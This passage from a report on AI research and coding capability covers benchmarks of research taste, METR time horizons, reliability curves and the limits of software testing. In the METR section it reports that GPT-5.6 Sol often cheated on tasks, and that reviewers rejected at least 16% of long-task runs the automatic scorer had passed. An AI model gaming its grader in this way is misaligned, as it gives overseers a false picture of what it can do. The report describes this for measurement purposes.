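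Opus 4.8 was also tested on TasteVal, where its multiplier was 0.84, not far below that of the best experts. A model can apparently come close to experts on a new problem and still add little to one that people have worked on for two years. METR's figures are out of date, because it tested the four models above and GPT-5.2 but not Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or anything newer. Opus 5.5's multiplier on TasteVal is almost three times that of Opus 4.8, so current models would probably do better on the speedrun too.

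### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI's ability to choose important research questions separately from its ability to design convincing studies. In their benchmark, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who once supervised Hall. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

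GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released from January 2026 onward came out ahead of him on design because they had learned to look for natural experiments. In these, an accident of law or history serves as a substitute for a controlled trial. Models still mostly lost to him on the importance of the question.

AI's win on design slightly overstates its ability. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become more demanding about this sort of evidence. The graders also judged the designs on paper, without testing whether the data were available and usable.

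The models' defeat on questions is harder to interpret. The human questions came from highly cited papers, so the models' ordinary proposals were compared with the most successful ones from a leading researcher's long career. A more serious problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is something an AI could aim at, or whether people partly value a question because a person asked it. If graders do not agree, their verdicts are weak evidence that a model's questions are bad, and would be equally weak evidence of success if a later model won.

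Baig and colleagues tried to get round this by keeping only the cases where experts do agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 53% to 68% after discussion, once Baig and colleagues dropped every judgement not held with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%.

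The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. This could be luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed at random, the chance of the best one reaching about 60% would have been roughly two in five. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which would be surprising if it were only guessing. Even a perfect judge would match the labels on only about 87% of pairs, because on the same simple assumptions as before, 77% agreement between researchers means that each is right about 87% of the time.

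Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a prompt, and the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well it answered. The models often did so anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised their scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different prompts.

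A model's agreement with researchers is a fair measure of whether it could replace a researcher who screens proposals, but a poorer measure of whether the proposals are good, because nobody carried them out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work by Si and colleagues in which experts initially preferred AI-generated ideas, but that advantage narrowed once the ideas were tested.

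Zhong and colleagues judged AI agents' research proposals by how closely they matched what researchers went on to do. They gave the agents the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people in the same fields published between January and August 2026. The baseline was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

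The agents chose the same problem as a human paper much more often than the same method. For instance, one 2026 paper adapted a trained model to a changing environment by updating a small set of added weights. An agent that chose the same problem left all the weights unchanged and had the model look up stored observations instead. Either approach could be sensible, which is a problem with using matches to measure quality. An agent gets no credit for an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026.

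Zhong and colleagues checked for this by having eleven reviewers score 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. These are the average scores out of 100.

| Source | Soundness | Contribution | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 50 | 54 | 71 | 49 |
| AI proposals, all six models | 39 | 45 | 50 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51 | 64 | 62 | 47 |
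| Llama 4 Scout | 14 | 18 | 36 | 23 |

Counting how many human ideas a model matches is a bad way to rank models by the quality of their ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most but got the worst reviews. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution.

The test may still provide some evidence about individual proposals. Reviewers gave AI proposals with no human counterpart an average of 47 for expected success and those with one 54, so they did not see the unmatched ideas as opportunities that people had missed. But the reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the test was only partly blind, and the people who wrote the human papers already knew how their experiments had turned out. The six models were also mostly small or cheap, so the results provide little evidence about the best models.

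Hall and Myers found that AI paired good study designs with weak questions, while Zhong and colleagues found that it paired familiar problems with unfamiliar methods. Differences between the models tested may explain part of this contrast, since SnyderBench included Fable 5.2, but differences in scoring probably explain more. A grader can recognise a good natural experiment that Snyder never thought of, whereas matching gives credit only for methods that somebody used. The case that AI is bad at designing studies is therefore weaker than the 18% figure suggests, and the case that it is bad at choosing questions rests mostly on judges who disagree with one another.

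*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. This result is harder to explain away as a difference in taste, because one would then expect some of the designs to have pleased at least one researcher. METR's staff also build evaluations for a living, so their opinion is a good guide to whether a design is useful.

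### Interpreting the results

There is less evidence about interpreting results, and much of it comes from reading what participants did in TasteVal. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless changes, each with a one in 20 chance of looking like a clear improvement. On average one will, and later experiments will build on it. In TasteVal a separate test score revealed such mistakes at the end, but researchers in a field without such a test might take years to notice them.

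Some of this carelessness may come from how people run the models. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times the ordinary version's, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

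Models are also getting better at predicting results, which lets a researcher skip experiments that would teach little. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply predicting that the next score will equal the last one and the best forecast that random variation between runs allows. If the trend holds, they will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

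METR's November update tested judgement more directly by having models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. No experiment can settle how good a philosophical argument is, so this result again depends on how much the human judges agreed. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding why will take much more work.

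Ease of checking does not explain every failure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone at the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Engineers can test code fairly quickly, while monitoring a training run takes some interpretation, so one might have expected agents to do better at the coding tasks if ease of checking were all that mattered. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

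Laboratory science also needs people at the start. Google's Co-Scientist uses a team of AI agents to refine hypotheses. When it was used at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre, it needed a human correction before it began, according to a September 2026 account in *Nature*. An expert can often fix a mistake at that stage in minutes. If nobody does, the mistake may affect every later experiment, and the results can look sound even though they answer the wrong question.

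Developers could probably train models to design better experiments by rewarding them on tasks like those in TasteVal, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading companies may not yet be training for this directly. Nobody has an equally good reward for choosing questions. Expert ratings are available within days but are unreliable, although Baig and colleagues improved them by having the experts talk to each other. Later use of a finding is a better guide to its value, but it takes as long to appear as it does for new mathematical concepts, and it cannot be measured for questions that nobody pursued.

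## How reliable are coding agents on long or unfamiliar software tasks?

Software developers seldom have to choose which problem to solve, because a customer or colleague has usually asked for the change. Tests can also check at least part of the work. AI has advanced quickly on tasks of this kind. Whether people can leave an agent unsupervised depends on how often it fails and whether anyone can predict which tasks it will fail.

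### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on software tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human needs. As METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gives each agent a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR also pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the suite has 228 tasks with about four human attempts at each, but that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

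The agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person takes to do the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and a larger β means that the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, and METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way. Both horizons measure how hard a task the agent can do rather than how long the agent takes, since agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

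Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April had the highest, with a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The file had no figures for newer leading models.

METR's estimate of the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Making this estimate requires tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar problem, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had enlarged the suite shortly before, in January, raising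 the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer.

Cheating is the other main problem, and longer tasks will not solve it. METR could not reliably measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Other models cheat too. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed.

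Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate of horizons, which METR puts at one doubling about every 129 days, is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

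Doublings of the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### A constant chance of failure

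An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails half the time on 16-hour tasks, which is far too often for unsupervised work. The useful measure is the length of task it can do with 99% or 99.9% reliability, but METR does not publish those horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would spoil the estimate. If a mistake in the scoring program makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% does not address reliability at all.

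Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to fill the gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is

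S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

In one simple model, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This would follow if a long task were a chain of subtasks that the agent must all get right, and if the agent seldom recovered from a mistake.

The horizon for any success rate p is T₅₀ multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, its 80% horizon is a little over five hours and its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes. At 99.9%, or one failure in a thousand, it could be trusted only with tasks that take a person about 83 seconds or less.

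The formula fitted METR's data from early 2025 fairly well, but it did badly on Claude Opus 4.5. From that model's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the formula predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Some of this gap was noise, and by October 2026, with the larger suite and a statistical correction, METR's estimate had risen to 49 minutes. The table compares the formula with the six recent models on Metavert's list.

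| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | 80% horizon METR measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
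| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min (96–402) |

Four of the six predictions fall inside the measured intervals and GPT-5.4's falls just outside, so no single model is strong evidence against the formula. Even Opus 4.6 would fit if its true 50% horizon were near the bottom of its own wide interval. But the formula was too optimistic for all six models. That bias is probably real, although the errors are not independent because the models attempted the same tasks.

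Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and k sets its shape. The chance of failure per minute is constant if k is 1, falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones, which are the ones that matter for high reliability.

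Estimates of a model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Mythos Preview, the constant-hazard formula gives 15 minutes. The kind of curve METR uses, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about three and a half minutes, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives less than two. In Hamilton's fits, the last two kinds of curve differed much more, by a factor of 20, and METR's kind fitted the data slightly better. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

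The formulas help answer a question Gorman's argument left open, whether each further step in reliability takes about as much effort as the last or much more. If hazard is constant, cutting failures tenfold on tasks of a given length requires a horizon ten times as long. That is about 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at 129 days per doubling. With a Weibull k of about 0.66, the value that fits Mythos Preview, it takes about 21 months. Either way, each further tenfold cut takes about as long as the one before, which matches the first possibility. This assumes that horizons keep doubling at the same pace and that k stays the same, as it roughly has so far. It also assumes that the curves hold at failure rates nobody has measured, and aircraft software has to meet rates many steps lower still.

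### Whether failures are random

A falling hazard does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. Going from very short tasks to one-hour tasks cuts the average success rate by 27%, but going from eight-hour to nine-hour tasks cuts it by less than 5%, because the agent already fails nearly all the harder tasks.

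Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Repeated runs at the same task can help to separate the possibilities. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its runs at tasks of a certain length. Two runs at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the agent has a 50% chance on each task, but 50% of the time if it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others.

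METR's data lie between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao mentions Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao used this agreement between runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, and found no model for which it clearly fell. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the hazard seemed to rise, as it would if early errors caused later ones. In the newer data, it seemed to rise for 9 of the 10 strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The apparent rise may also mean only that the time a task takes people is a loose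 measure of its difficulty for an AI. To find out, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and check how often the agent was still on course.

Whether an agent fails the same tasks on every run matters more for autonomy than whether the hazard rises or falls. If failures were random slips, a company could run the agent several times and keep the majority answer. When the agent fails the same task every time, repetition is of little use. But if the company could recognise the tasks at which the agent always succeeds, it could let it do those unsupervised, even if its average success rate were mediocre. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's original paper, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. This model fits the pattern of consistent success or failure better than a chain of subtasks does, and it explains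 the 2025 data about as well as a constant hazard.

### Measuring reliability directly

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of software engineering depends on reliability being separate from capability. They helped test this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper borrows its definition of reliability, which has four dimensions, from aviation, nuclear power and car making.

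| Dimension | What it means | How Rabanser and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time | Repeated each task and compared results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Small changes in conditions do not throw it | Made tools fail, renamed or reordered data fields, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Its confidence matches its success | Compared its stated confidence with the outcome |
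| Safety | Its failures do limited harm | Had a language model judge which rules it broke and how badly |

Researchers scored 15 models on twelve measures across two benchmarks. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only a little, and the researchers identified consistency and predictability as most in need of work. The overall reliability score averages three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

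The way Rabanser and colleagues score consistency may explain part of this result. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This keeps the measure separate from ability, as they intended, but it also means that a model's score on a problem drops from 1 to 0 when it improves from never solving the problem to solving it half the time. As models improve, their scores fall on problems they start to solve occasionally and rise on problems they start to solve every time, so the average may barely change. Consistency also includes whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, which matters to an auditor but has little to do with whether the finished program works.

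Reliability on tasks of a fixed length has improved. In early 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, the curve for Mythos Preview implies about 91% success on tasks of that length. But the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has not shrunk. It was about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between four and ten for the six models in the table of horizons. Agents become dependable on tasks that used to be hard for them, while people start giving them new hard tasks on which they are erratic. Both METR's trend and the finding of Rabanser and colleagues are consistent with this pattern.

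The results of the robustness and predictability tests are harder to dismiss. An agent that fails because a database returns its columns in a different order has a fault that greater ability should have fixed. If an agent can't predict when it is likely to fail, its users can't identify which tasks it can do alone, even if its failures are quite regular.

### Success rates inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work, so AI companies' records of their own tasks are a useful check on benchmark results. OpenAI began publishing such records in September 2026 and extended them in November. It estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. These tasks are about twice as long as those on which agents succeeded 46% of the time. If agents were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, as Ord's first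 model assumes, their success rate on the longer tasks would be 0.46², or 21%. Success in real work, as on METR's suite, therefore falls more slowly with task length than that model implies.

OpenAI's agents succeed much less often than METR's figures would suggest. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, had a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours, and METR's curve for it implies about 62% success on three-hour tasks. That month, OpenAI's agents had a 23% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, even though the company's researchers probably had models at least as good as GPT-5.4.

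In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates from company charts that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Google's chart, published when it released Gemini Argon, covers only a single period. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam calculates that if METR's trend had continued, current models would have 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the benchmark is a badly misleading guide to what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between the two is growing.

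The main reply is that the two sets of figures are based on the working times of different kinds of people. METR's times come from people who have never seen the task before, and METR says they best represent what a new employee or freelance contractor would need. A specialist who works on the same system every day could be up to ten times as fast, according to an estimate that Naam accepts. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore count as two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, close to the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's agents were probably better than Mythos Preview by October, though, so some gap should remain. If the projections are right, the gap is a factor of three or four, and it would be larger if specialists are typically less than ten times as fast.

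The remaining gap is small enough that ordinary causes could explain it. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks specified features of it. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake. A mistake in a large training run, however, can waste a great deal of money. Researchers may also give agents the tasks they least want to do themselves, and those tasks may not be typical.

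Naam's case that the gap is growing is weaker than his case that it exists. He relies on the 80% success level, where the estimate depends on very short tasks and is sensitive to failures the agent didn't cause. If one task in ten is impossible as stated, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for this, but his adjustment is uncertain. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks rose quickly, although the company's estimates of both success and task length may be wrong.

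Naam's figures are still more relevant to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. A manager wants to know how often the agent will finish the work of her own staff, who know their systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) made this comparison directly by testing six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

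### Unfamiliar code

A specialist differs from a newcomer largely in familiarity with the system. Someone who has maintained a payroll system for ten years may fix a fault in 15 minutes, while a newcomer spends two hours learning how the system works before making the same fix. An agent starts every task as a newcomer unless someone has recorded what it learned from earlier work. It makes up for some of this by reading much faster than a person, but reading doesn't help when nobody has written down the information it needs, such as why a strange piece of code must stay as it is.

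*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the MIT article quoted at the start of this report, identified unfamiliar code as one of the main obstacles to automation. Companies keep most of their code private, and it follows local conventions and uses internal libraries that were not in models' training data. A model may therefore call functions that do not exist or break rules that every employee knows. When it searches the codebase for an example to follow, it may find code that looks similar but does something else. Gu and colleagues described a related problem with rare programming languages and specialised libraries, which have little published code to train on. They also listed long-range planning, benchmarks that were too small and self-contained, and the difficulty of working with a model that does not show which parts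 of its answer are uncertain.

METR's time horizons show that long tasks have become much less of an obstacle since then. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so the results are stronger evidence that agents can keep working towards a goal than that they can plan a change across a large, old codebase.

Rare languages also seem less of an obstacle, at least where a checker exists. Lean has far less published code than Python or Java, but Claude and Alpöge still wrote the Riemann proof in it. Most rare languages, however, offer much weaker checks than Lean. An invented language would be a cleaner test of unfamiliarity. Researchers could give an agent the same problems in Python and in a language created for the experiment, with a full manual, the same checks and equally good error messages. Any drop in success would then come from the lack of existing code in the new language. Rabanser and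 colleagues used a mild version of this idea when they renamed data fields in their tests.

Private code remains an obstacle, though OpenAI's figures suggest it is less of one than before. Agents there now complete far more of the company's research tasks than in March, and those tasks presumably rely heavily on internal systems. But privacy cannot be the whole explanation, because they were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them (35% success) or writing code to run finished models. An agent can usefully monitor a run by reading measurements and noticing when they look wrong. Code that runs finished models has to fit closely with other software and specialised hardware, so missing knowledge may cause more failures there. OpenAI's figures do not separate this from other explanations, such as the tasks simply being harder.

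Benchmarks have improved too. Older ones usually counted a change as correct if it passed the project's tests, but the project's maintainer, who is responsible for the code, may still reject it because it duplicates an existing function or will be hard to modify later. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. If that score is close to the share of changes a maintainer would accept, a person would still need to correct or reject about half of the best agent's work on these tasks.

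There has been less progress on getting models to show where they are unsure. A contractor who is new to a codebase can be safe to employ if she knows what she does not understand and asks about it. If an agent did the same, a maintainer would need to read only the changes it flagged. But the agent would have to flag nearly all of its bad changes. If half of its changes were bad and it flagged 90% of those and none of the good ones, one in eleven of the unflagged changes would still be bad.

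## Why can testing alone not show that critical software is safe?

Testing an aircraft's flight control software until the results were convincing would take hundreds of thousands of years, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company that doesn't trust a coding agent therefore can't rely on testing alone for such software, though doing so may be reasonable for a payroll system.

The usual target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, the target is not excessive.

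The target applies to a whole system, such as the flight controls, rather than to software itself. Engineers can estimate how often a circuit board will fail from how long similar boards have lasted, but software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. A program's failure rate therefore depends partly on how often it receives such inputs, so the same program can fail at different rates in different environments.

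The avionics standard of the time set no failure rate for software, on the grounds that nobody could estimate one with enough confidence. For much the same reason, a standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the billion-hour figure comes from an analysis of acceptable risk, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

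### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a program fails at an average rate of λ per hour under realistic conditions. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a test so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives

t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

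Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. Testing a single copy for a year supports a claim of no better than one failure in about 2,900 hours.

Those figures also assume that the program never fails during testing. If it fails once, the total testing required rises to about 4.7/λ. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and strictly the count starts again from zero, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault.

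Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether removing faults during testing could count toward showing that software is reliable. They took six programs whose failure rates had fallen as bugs were fixed, and assumed that the trend would continue. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

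Faster testing can help when a program is idle most of the time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving one input a day could meet their target after about 16 months of testing, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control program has no idle time to skip. Engineers can run many simulated copies instead, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The results then depend on how realistic the simulator is and on how reliably each answer is checked. If a fault is triggered by a kind of gust that the simulator leaves out, the tests will not reveal it, however long they run.

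They also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can show. British nuclear guidelines from around 1990 assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it was, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to provide the remaining protection. By the same formula, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and running that many tests is feasible. Testing can therefore provide much of the evidence for safety when engineers design the plant so that no single program has to be extraordinarily reliable.

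### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers seldom know nothing about a program before they test it. To take account of this, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no view and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

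A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. In one example, an observer finishes a 1,000-hour test believing that the program has even odds of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so nearly all the confidence came from something other than the test.

The company's record is one source of evidence. If its last n projects all met their targets, and the observer again starts with no view, the chance that the next one will meet its targets is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%, which is far from certainty. Confirming that those ten programs were ultra-reliable would also take an enormous number of operating hours, and nobody has a good measure of how closely a new program resembles old ones.

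In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini emphasised a more promising approach, which is to estimate the probability that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Careful design and mathematical proof are evidence that it has none. If a program has a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults, it has at most a 10% chance of ever causing a catastrophe, however long it flies. This is about the same risk as meeting the billion-hour target would imply for a fleet of a thousand aircraft over 30 years. But if the program does have such a fault, it could cause a crash in the first month. Engineers also still need good evidence for the 90% figure.

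### Why a second program or checker may not help much

Another way to avoid impossible amounts of testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion.

Butler and Finelli object that no feasible test can establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would think the system was over 300 times more reliable than it is.

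Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using less reliable programs, where joint failures are common enough to count. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

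Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Several forgot, for instance, that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Versions can also fail together without any common misunderstanding, because some inputs are harder than others. An input that makes one version fail is more likely to be a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so they concluded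 only that voting helps less than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. Of the million inputs, 429 caused at least two of these programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language often didn't prevent this mistake.

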